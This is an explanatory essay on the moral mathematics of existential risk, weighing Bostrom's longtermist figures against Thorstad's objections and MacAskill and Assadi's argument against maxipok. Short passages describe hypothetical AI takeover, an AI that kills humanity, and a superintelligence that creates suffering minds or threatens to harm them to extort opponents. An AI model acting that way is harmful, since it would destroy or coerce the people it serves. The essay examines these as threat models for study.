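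These calculations depend on the moral assumptions of the simple impersonal view, on which the value of good lives adds up without limit. They also depend on the empirical assumption, which is easier to miss, that all 10¹⁶ people will get to live if humanity avoids the catastrophe.

Bostrom addressed his strongest claim to "standard utilitarians", who already accept his moral assumptions. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four". He concluded that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should treat it as very important but not dominant, because extinction in 2003 would have taken about forty years of life from each of six billion people, a loss he thought comparable to world poverty or disease. If they think people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, they should want technology to arrive quickly as well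 as safely.

The maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, simplifies these calculations because it needs only one probability. However, it ignores trajectory changes, which would make a surviving civilisation better or worse. Maxipok differs from maximin, which recommends the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since nobody can rule out extinction completely, the worst result of every action includes it, and Bostrom remarks that maximin would therefore have people live as if there were no tomorrow. Not all defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, rely on Bostrom's early formulations. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they miss newer versions such as Toby Ord's.

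### Danger that returns every century

Bostrom calculates as if humanity had to escape existential catastrophe only once. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if the danger recurs. He assumes for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value and that the value of happy lives adds up, so a utilitarian cannot dismiss his objection as a disagreement about ethics.

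He begins with a model of Ord's. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. In every century there is the same chance, *r*, of a catastrophe that wipes humanity out, and a century counts only if humanity gets to the end of it. The chance of completing one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of completing two is (1 − *r*)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

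If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the future is only that of four centuries, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*. Survival secures the value of this century plus that of the future after it, which together come to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore

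*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The *r* cancels out, so the value of reducing this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, because later centuries are just as dangerous. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk is 2 per cent per century, halving it for this century gains the same amount. Removing this century's risk altogether gains one century's value.

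With a billion people per century and a constant existential risk of 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10⁹ expected lives, compared with 10¹⁶ in Bostrom's example. Reducing this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point then saves 50 expected lives, compared with a hundred million in his example.

Half a century of human existence is still enormously valuable, since billions of people live in it. A government that could halve the risk would have an excellent reason to do so, and Thorstad accepts that the work may be well worth funding. He disputes the claim that the work is so valuable that even a tiny contribution to it does more good than any ordinary good deed.

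He then tries to rescue that claim by making the model more generous. Each century might be better than the last, with more people living longer lives. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like this one. Even if an action today could lower the risk in every future century, a 10 per cent cut would be worth five-ninths of a century, and a 90 per cent cut would be worth 45. The gains become astronomical only when the risk per year or per century is already very low, so people who think humanity is in great danger have the weakest grounds for claiming astronomical gains.

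Faster growth in value would change this. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that even a doomed civilisation might first fill space with happy digital minds. Suppose every century after this one is worth a billion times as much as this one, while the risk stays at 20 per cent per century. Halving this century's risk is then worth 400 million times the value of this century. Thorstad thinks growth on that scale is unlikely and points out that it would have to begin soon. If he is right about growth, the case for astronomical value depends on the danger going away.

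### The time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected future of about 10,000 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which adds about 1,000 centuries in expectation. If the risk were 20 per cent in every century, the same reduction this century would add half a century.

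The danger has to pass quickly. Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and let *S* be the value of the safe future that follows them. The gain from cutting this century's risk by *f* is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*.

The first part cannot exceed the value of one century. The second can be huge, but each extra century at 20 per cent risk shrinks it by a fifth, because people who survive this century may die in the next. The table gives the value of cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like this one.

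| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should spend a lot to survive the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does about today's danger, so he might as well enjoy himself.

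History gives some support to part of the hypothesis. Humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, which would have been practically impossible if the risk had been 20 per cent a century. If the risk is that high today, it has risen recently, so it might also fall. But the usual explanation for the rise is that people have invented more destructive technology, and they will presumably go on inventing it, which seems to be a reason to expect more danger in later centuries.

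The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord developed the idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may yet acquire patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in risk of a thousandfold or more. Unity, for example, might come from a world government. But the United States contains about 4 per cent of the world's people, and India and China more than 15 per cent each, so a world government would have at most about 25 times as many citizens to protect as any of the three. It might therefore care up to 25 times as much about existential risk, which would help, but not nearly enough to reduce the risk a thousandfold.

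In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In his model, this can push the risk towards zero after an initial rise. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but he has two main doubts. First, the model assumes that consumption causes the danger, whereas most of the feared catastrophes come from new technology, and safety research can itself produce dangerous technology, such as a system for steering asteroids away from the Earth that could also steer them towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though every country would prefer the others to pay.

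Settling other planets, the third familiar suggestion, would protect people very well from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century and the total risk at one in six. A colony on Mars would probably not be much of an obstacle to a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but people will not have them for a very long time.

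Thorstad's criticisms leave out the argument that matters most here, which is that an aligned superintelligence would end the dangerous period. *High risk, low reward* sets AI aside as too large a subject, and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, concludes only that the arguments which do not appeal to AI are too weak. An aligned superintelligence could spot engineered diseases early, enforce treaties against terrible weapons and stop anyone from building an unaligned rival. The argument would also explain why risk should be high now and low later. Creating the first superintelligence may be extremely dangerous, but people have to do it only once, whereas the risk from asteroids recurs.

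This is a better argument than the other three, but a lot would have to go right. A risk of 0.01 per cent a century means an average of one fatal failure in a million years, and the AI would have to stay aligned through all its upgrades and replacements in that time. The power to prevent every catastrophe for a million years is also the power a permanent dictatorship would need. If the wrong people held it, the period of danger would end in an existential catastrophe that left survivors.

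The argument also fits less well if humanity survives because governments ban superintelligence, as MIRI wants. There is then no guardian, and the danger returns whenever the ban breaks down. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. A ban can still have astronomical value if it gives people time to solve alignment or find some other permanent protection, but otherwise it mostly postpones the danger.

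### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published calculations. He accuses Bostrom of confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all of them. If the risk is *r* in each of *N* centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which approaches certainty over the ten million centuries in Bostrom's example. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk below about two in a million per century. Even a cut of 10⁻⁸ in cumulative risk may therefore require every generation to be about 100,000 times safer than one that runs a 20 per cent risk, and people alive today cannot control the risks their distant descendants take. Bostrom could answer that he meant a cut in one early danger, with safety afterwards, but then his calculation assumes a time of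 perils.

One objection to these calculations is that they ignore background risk, since preventing one catastrophe does not prevent the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons and accidents by 1 per cent. Assuming a future of ten billion people for a million years, they estimated on their most favourable figures that the programme would save a year of life for 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, more than the roughly $100 he estimates for the best global health charities. The same correction applies to AI if other dangers would remain, but much less if an aligned superintelligence would deal with them too.

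His remaining complaint is that these calculations use the number of people a region could support when they should use the number it will contain. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, and in many countries they are now too low to keep the population steady. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, which is less than a 300,000th of Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

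Even if humanity settles space, the expected-value case for preventing extinction depends on later extinction risk being low. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that spending to prevent extinction beat spending on global health if later extinction risk stayed below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad replaced the non-stop expansion with settlers who spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15 per cent a century.

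The population argument is the least secure of the three. Long forecasts of fertility assume that people's habits will change little over centuries. In a comment on Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt objects that groups who have more children will eventually make up more of the population, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad answers that children often abandon their parents' preference for large families. He leaves digital minds out of his estimates but admits that they could multiply far more readily than people. Bostrom's largest numbers depend on such minds, so the demographic evidence has little bearing on those numbers.

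### Whether the objections were already answered

Replying to Mathers in the same discussion, the economist Philip Trammell says that every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism was "refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". His one worked example comes from a different paper, *The Scope of Longtermism*, where Thorstad argues that the best action rarely does most of its good in the distant future. Trammell answers that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already described an action open to anyone with a dollar to give away, which is to support the search for dangerous asteroids. They argued that this does more than twice as much good in the long term as the best global health charity does in the short term. Thorstad accepts that an earlier asteroid survey was a good investment for the future, and Trammell sees nothing in the paper to show that donations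 today are different.

This is a good reply to that paper, but it does little to support the case for work on AI risk. Nobody can predict the effects of an AI safety project the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objects that longtermists are defending AI work with an example that has quite different premises. Trammell responds that he is defending neither AI work nor longtermism, only pointing out that someone had already answered Thorstad's argument. The example is also awkward for people who fear AI most, because if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone in the next few decades, tracking asteroids will probably save no one. This is Thorstad's own point about background risk.

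The more direct reply is that Thorstad's argument works only if his models are almost certainly right. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would kill humanity first. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable, but the value is still astronomical. The same reasoning applies to the example of halving a 20 per cent risk. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk never falls and a 10 per cent chance that it drops to 0.01 per cent next century, the expected gain is about 100 centuries. If the chance of the drop is only 1 per cent, the gain is still about ten centuries.

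So showing that the time of perils is unlikely is not enough to defeat the argument, but defenders have to be careful about which possibility they assign their 10 per cent probability to. Suppose it is equally likely that risk is 40 per cent in every century and that it is 0.01 per cent in every century. Halving this century's risk then gains only half a century, because the formula gives *fv* in both cases. Using the average risk this century, about 20 per cent, and the average value of the future, about 5,000 centuries, would wrongly give a gain of 500 centuries. The averages mislead because the future is long only in the case where there is little risk to remove. For the gain to be astronomical, risk must be high now and low later, and the effort in question must be able to reduce the present risk.

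A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post makes a related objection. The original argument was that risky technology might rob a huge number of people of their lives. The revised one also needs that technology to be capable of removing all other risks, and people who doubt that superintelligence is possible will reject it. In an interview transcribed in the discussion that Mathers began, Thorstad compares such concessions to shedding zeros. A defender will say that her estimate can lose eight zeros over population, and then that it can lose nine over the time of perils, but she has to subtract all seventeen together. That would reduce an estimate of 10¹⁶ to less than one. It would reduce 10⁵² to 10³⁵, which is still huge, but the argument would then depend on a chance of one in 10¹⁷.

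### Bets on tiny probabilities

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is the view that for any good you could have for certain, a tiny probability of a sufficiently larger good is better, however tiny the probability. It follows from maximising expected value if there is no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Pascal's mugging is the standard example of what seems wrong with it. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return. You think there is one chance in 10²⁰ that he is telling the truth. The expected gain is ten billion lives, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. If you were more sceptical, he could promise more lives.

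One response is to become more sceptical as the promise grows, so that a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less credible. This is sensible with muggers, who can easily name a larger number. Bentham's Bulldog objects that it cannot be a general rule, because if there is any reasonable chance that the probability falls more slowly than the prize grows, huge prizes dominate the calculation again. By the same reasoning, he says the future has infinite expected value, since there is some chance that people will learn to create infinitely many happy minds. A commenter replies that there is some chance of this whatever anyone does, so every action has infinite expected value and the calculation no longer helps anyone choose. Thorstad adds that humans can reach only a finite region of space.

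People can also reject fanaticism outright by ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose ten million people could each reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one in ten million, and together they would prevent it for certain. If they all ignore chances below one in a million, none of them acts and the catastrophe happens. The threshold could instead apply to the group's combined effect, but then someone has to decide which actions to count together.

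A milder rule also faces a problem. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten million lives seems better than saving one million for certain. Saving a hundred million seems better still, even if the probability is again multiplied by 0.99. After about 2,750 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. Someone who prefers saving the million for certain to that gamble must either refuse one of the steps or deny that preferring each option to the one before commits her to preferring the last to the first. Refusing a step means that no increase in the number of lives, however large, can make up for some small drop in probability. Both answers are hard to accept, and philosophers have not agreed on a better one.

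Many people who worry about AI deny that the Pascal's mugging objection applies to them. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and many estimates for AI alone are several per cent or more. An engineer's warning that a bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing is not a Pascal's mugging. This reply is fair for governments and large AI companies, which might change the risk by whole percentage points. It does not apply to Bostrom's figure of 10⁻²⁰, which is the amount by which an action changes the risk, not the risk itself. The probability that survival would lead to an enormous future might also be tiny, even if the danger is not. Tarsney, quoted by another commenter in the discussion of Mathers's question, concluded that the case for longtermism may need either "plausible but non-obvious empirical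 claims" or a tolerance for fanaticism.

For individuals, the chance of making a difference is usually tiny too. Suppose that the doctor who treats malaria would save 500 patients over the rest of her career, and that by moving to AI safety she would lower this century's existential risk by one in ten billion. If we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, moving would save a million lives in expectation. If each century has ten billion people and the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, it would save five. Moving would save more lives in expectation than staying if she thinks there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent next century and stay there. She would still almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, and someone else would have to treat her 500 patients.

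## Models that weigh survival against a better future

Bostrom and Thorstad both fix the value of each future century, then ask how likely people are to reach it. But people might also change how valuable those centuries are. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Preventing extinction makes the curve longer, and better values or institutions could make it higher. If a slight rise lasted a billion years, it could add as much area as a substantial cut in the risk of extinction.

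In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi use this possibility to argue against maxipok. They accept strong longtermism for the sake of argument but deny that it requires putting survival first.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Their formula compares an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which people waste the money or time they could have spent on *x*. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they do *x*, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do *x* and no catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. A future with a catastrophe counts as worth nothing, so the gain from doing *x* is PxKx − PbKb, which equals

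(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose that advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 1 when humanity survives, then Pb = 0.99, Kb = 1, Px = 1 and Kx = 0.95. The two terms are

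existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

Forming the government lowers the value of the future by 0.04. It is still the right choice under maxipok, because that rule is based only on the chance of catastrophe, and a future with 95 per cent of its potential value is not a catastrophe.

The verdict depends on the size of the risk. At 5 per cent the two terms would cancel out, and at 20 per cent the government would be well worth having. The verdict also depends on the assumption that the danger comes only once. If terrorists could try again every century, with a 1 per cent risk each time, humanity could expect 99 more centuries. A government that kept the risk at 0.1 per cent would raise that to 999, worth about 949 even after the 5 per cent deduction.

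Two actions that add equally to the chance of survival can differ in value because they can have different effects on K. The simple inference that draws people to maxipok therefore fails. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* sets out that inference: the future is worth a huge amount if humanity survives and almost nothing if it does not, so an action's value must be roughly proportional to how much it adds to the chance of survival.

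The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on MacAskill and Assadi's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, objects that one counterexample does not matter much. He says maxipok is a heuristic, so people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. This is fair to Bostrom, who called it a rule of thumb. But MacAskill and Assadi are attacking a stronger claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. If that were true, nobody would need to look for the best actions among those that do little for survival.

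### Whether futures are all or nothing

The stronger claim would be true if possible futures fell into two tight clusters, one very good and one nearly worthless, and no one could bring about a future outside them. K would then hardly vary, so only P would be left to work on. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They consider three ways to defend it, though it looks implausible at first because a permanent dictator could presumably make the world anything from wonderful to horrific.

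Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations, once they were good enough, would gradually converge on the best possible course. On this view, a society that achieved 1 per cent of what is possible would go on to achieve 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might work out what is morally best and not care. If he suspected that moral arguments would change his mind, he might make sure he never heard them.

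A subtler argument for convergence is that people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves, so those who are rich enough will spend nearly everything on morality, even if they care about it only a little. This holds if their preferences have the form U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims, and f levels off while g keeps rising steadily. But they may be wrong about what is good, and fill galaxies with temples to their god. Or they may want more and more of something selfish, such as extra years of life. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* answers that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, would pool their evidence and come to agree. That seems too optimistic about who will be in charge. The commenter also grants that someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help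 cows could share all their evidence and still want different things.

If there were a ceiling on value, a near-best future might be easy to reach. Few people would trade a world without war, with a hundred billion people at any time and nearly all of them happy and free, for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. This suggests that such a world already has a good part of the maximum possible value, though strictly, refusing the trade implies only that nothing better is a thousand times as good. One way to express a ceiling on value is V = f(Σvᵢ), where vᵢ is the wellbeing of person *i* and f is a function that flattens out as the total grows.

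However, the ceiling can't be so low that humanity is already near it and has little to gain by surviving, or so high that many surviving civilisations will fall well short. A ceiling also makes the value of what people do today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or how many aliens there are, because everyone's wellbeing counts towards the same total. If there are a great many happy aliens, anything humans do moves the total only a short way along the curve. The curve is nearly straight over that distance, so someone who believed in the ceiling would act much as if there were none.

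Suffering poses a further problem because there is apparently no limit to how bad a future can be. Ten solar systems full of beings in agony seem about ten times as bad as one, and about 10²² star systems are within reach. If good outcomes stop adding value once one system is full of happy people, while misery keeps adding up, then a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills every system with misery makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. Anyone who disregards tiny probabilities can reject this conclusion, but she still has to give up Dichotomy, because bad futures could be anywhere between slightly and unimaginably bad.

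The third defence is that the best use of resources may be so good that everything else is negligible by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If it produces more than a thousand times as much value as other likely uses, a civilisation that makes it has a superb future, and the futures of other civilisations are worth relatively little. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that does not support this defence, because people can deliberately make rare arrangements, as they do when they build cars.

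Human experience gives mixed evidence about how much better an experience could be than the best we have had. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and over half of the respondents to one survey said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Most people would also presumably prefer ten years as good as their best moments to three days of the best experience possible followed by years of neutral existence, or find the choice hard. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so they do not seem to think that the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times better than the best they have had. They may just lack imagination. Evolution made terrible pain easier to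 produce than great joy, since an animal can lose everything in a minute but cannot gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of mind might have far higher peaks. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

They also give two general arguments against Dichotomy. The better one is that different groups may divide up the universe. If half the stars go to people who make valorium and half to people who build temples, the future is worth about half of what it could have been, however much better valorium is. A commenter objects that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, so every future would have much the same value and what mattered most would be surviving until the division. Averaging would make the total predictable, but the total would still depend on how many of the groups had good values when space settlement began, and people can influence that beforehand.

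The other general argument is that if you are unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or are spread out evenly, your overall probability distribution puts some weight on the middle. That alone is not enough, because the middle would hardly matter if the best futures were vastly better when Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this objection leads to fanaticism. Someone who gives extra weight to the theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary uses should give even more to a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and then to one on which it is ten billion times better, since there is no good reason to think each theory is a hundred times less likely than the one before.

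Together these arguments make strict Dichotomy hard to believe, but a looser version may be enough to support maxipok. Cotton-Barratt finds it plausible that most lock-ins that steered humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of its potential value. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. Another commenter notes that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on whose values should shape it.

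### How much room for improvement

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) models the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding a nearly worthless future and F is the value of the future if people do avoid one, as a fraction of the best they could feasibly achieve. He uses illustrative figures of S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. Removing all the risk would then add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future as good as feasible without changing the risk would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Even raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

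Improving the future offers more to gain than ensuring survival whenever S is larger than F. If F is 10 per cent, existential risk has to be below 90 per cent for this to hold, as MacAskill observes in a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. MIRI's leaders put the risk higher than that, so the calculation would not persuade them. Nor would it persuade someone who thinks that the peaceful world of a hundred billion people is 90 per cent as good as anything could be. She might put F at 0.9, and removing a 20 per cent risk would then add 0.18, compared with 0.08 for perfecting the future. The factor of 36 comes largely from the view that a world most people would call a utopia achieves only a small fraction of the value that is possible.

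Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that worlds in need of rescue tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and F at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and F at 1 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent and the average F is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is badly run. The future they save is therefore worth only 1.9 per cent of the best in expectation, about a fifth of what the average F suggests.

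This doesn't show that an extra hour of work does more good when spent on improving the future. A company can fund alignment research on its own, whereas good rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems would need laws, and probably treaties. Some of the people who would have to agree to those rules might lose out under them. Early work could also be irrelevant by the time the decisions are made. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that work on improving the future is roughly comparable in priority to work on survival.

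### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Empires, religions and constitutions have all faded or changed, so a sceptic might conclude that only extinction has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this conclusion would justify only maximising the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives, which is a narrower rule than maxipok. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation, so the narrower rule gives no reason to stop it.

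In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad in the long run must believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. Someone who trusts their own judgement about the quality of such a distant future cannot easily say that it is hopeless to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. They might answer that any two human futures are more alike than a human future and an AI's, but MacAskill thinks human futures could also differ enormously in value.

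He doubts that even ordinary extinction would leave the universe empty. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the chance that the region stays empty is one quarter. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is then worth about 75 per cent less than it would be if extinction were certain to leave the region empty.

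To answer the sceptic, MacAskill needs effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and that change its value in a predictable direction. He thinks AI could make such effects possible because it removes what used to bring old orders down. A victorious government that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI to understand and enforce it, give that AI control over the army and police, and store copies in many places. As the working AIs learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this, in the American case, to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.

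Several other changes would help a dictatorship last. Dictators have always died, but a Stalin who could upload his mind could stay in power and fill the Politburo with copies of himself. A government that designed its citizens could make them loyal, so it would need no secret police. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first may keep them. A regime would not need all of these advantages at the start. If it could hold power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, it could use those twenty to secure forty more.

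MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so it could not last forever. But Bostrom's calculation of 10¹⁶ lives covers only a billion years, so such a power could last for the whole future he counts. A more worrying problem for the theory, raised by a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, is that an AI that keeps learning may come to understand its own concepts differently, and a constitution that protects "persons" could end up protecting something its drafters never had in mind. Checking the AI against a stored copy of the original would catch some of this drift, but the copy would also have to apply its old concepts to situations it had never encountered.

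### Not knowing whether an effect is good

An effect that lasts for a billion years gives us a reason to act only if we can tell whether it is good or bad. The objection that we cannot tell is known as cluelessness. Some ignorance of this kind is harmless. If you drive to work by a different road, you may change which people meet and therefore who is born for the rest of history, but you have no more reason to expect the change to be good than bad, so the possibilities cancel. The problem is harder when there are serious arguments on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

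In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that whether speeding up progress is good or bad depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose people reach every future discovery a year early. If the Sun will end human history on a fixed date, humanity gets an extra year at its most advanced. But if one of humanity's own inventions will end it, the end also comes a year early, and humanity exists for one year less.

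The world-government example stipulates a loss of 5 per cent, but real governments would have to guess the effect. A world government might crush dissent, but it might also prevent wars and restrain the cruellest regimes. Suppose it is equally likely to make the future 5 per cent better or 5 per cent worse. The expected trajectory impact is then zero, so the +0.01 from preventing extinction makes the world government the better choice. To reject it, someone would have to be more than 60 per cent confident that it would be harmful, since 0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.01, which exactly cancels the gain from preventing extinction. Few people could honestly claim much more confidence than that about the effects of an institution over a billion years.

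So cluelessness tends to favour prioritising survival, but it can also weaken the case for doing so, because preventing extinction is good in the long run only if the future will be better than an empty universe and better than whatever would replace us. The case for saving the eight billion people alive today does not depend on how the long-run future turns out.

### Futures worse than extinction

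The formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, but some futures could be worse than no future at all. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. This could happen even if most people were happy. If one person in a thousand lived in torment in a civilisation that filled a galaxy, their total suffering would far exceed that caused by all the wars and famines in history.

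An indifferent superintelligence might cause such suffering by accident. Pain is useful for controlling behaviour, so an AI that needed trillions of workers might build them to feel it. It might also run detailed simulations of people to study them, then delete the simulations. Or it might threaten to create suffering minds to extort something from an opponent who cared about them. People could also be responsible, for example if the creators of the first superintelligence gave everyone alive a planet and did not oversee what they did there.

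Partly successful alignment could be worse than complete failure. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with people may have little use for minds like ours, whereas one that has learned human values almost correctly would try to fill the universe with minds and may have learned the wrong thing about suffering. Some Victorian doctors objected to anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, and an AI that gave too much weight to past values might make the same mistake on a larger scale. Sotala and Gloor therefore want research on fail-safes, such as a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks. They still recommend general alignment work, since hardly anyone wants these outcomes and an aligned superintelligence could prevent them.

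Suppose a good future is worth +1, extinction 0 and a hellish future −B. If humanity survives and the chance of hell is *q*, survival is worth (1 − *q*) − *q*B, which is positive only if *q* is less than 1/(1 + B). If the hellish future is exactly as bad as the good one is good, survival is better than extinction only if the chance of hell is below 50 per cent. If B is 99, a 1 per cent chance of hell cancels out the value of survival. Shifting one percentage point of probability from hell to extinction then does 99 times as much good as shifting one from extinction to a good future.

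The answer therefore depends on B and *q*, and people disagree about both. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering equally, so they might accept a lot of misery in exchange for much more happiness. Others think that nothing could make up for torture. As for *q*, Sotala and Gloor cite Carl Shulman's argument that if pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, even a slight bias towards kindness would leave more deliberately created joy than misery. They also cite another writer's view that people are mostly lazy, not evil, and give up cruel practices once there is an easier way to get what they want. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that many lives could be worse than death if people were free to end them, but the workers and simulated people in these examples would not have that freedom.

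### The recent shift away from extinction

In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that longtermists she knows used to worry mainly about events that would kill everyone, and now worry more about risks such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She finds this puzzling because extinction is clearly permanent, and she thinks it is extremely hard to affect anything else over trillions of years.

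She considers three changes in the world that might justify it. Alignment looks more promising than it did a decade ago, now that AI systems can work out what people want from a short, vague request. AI progress has also been too fast for governments to keep up, yet gradual enough for ambitious people to see what is coming and plan to control it. And the American government seems less respectful of the separation of powers, and more hostile to AI safety laws, than people expected.

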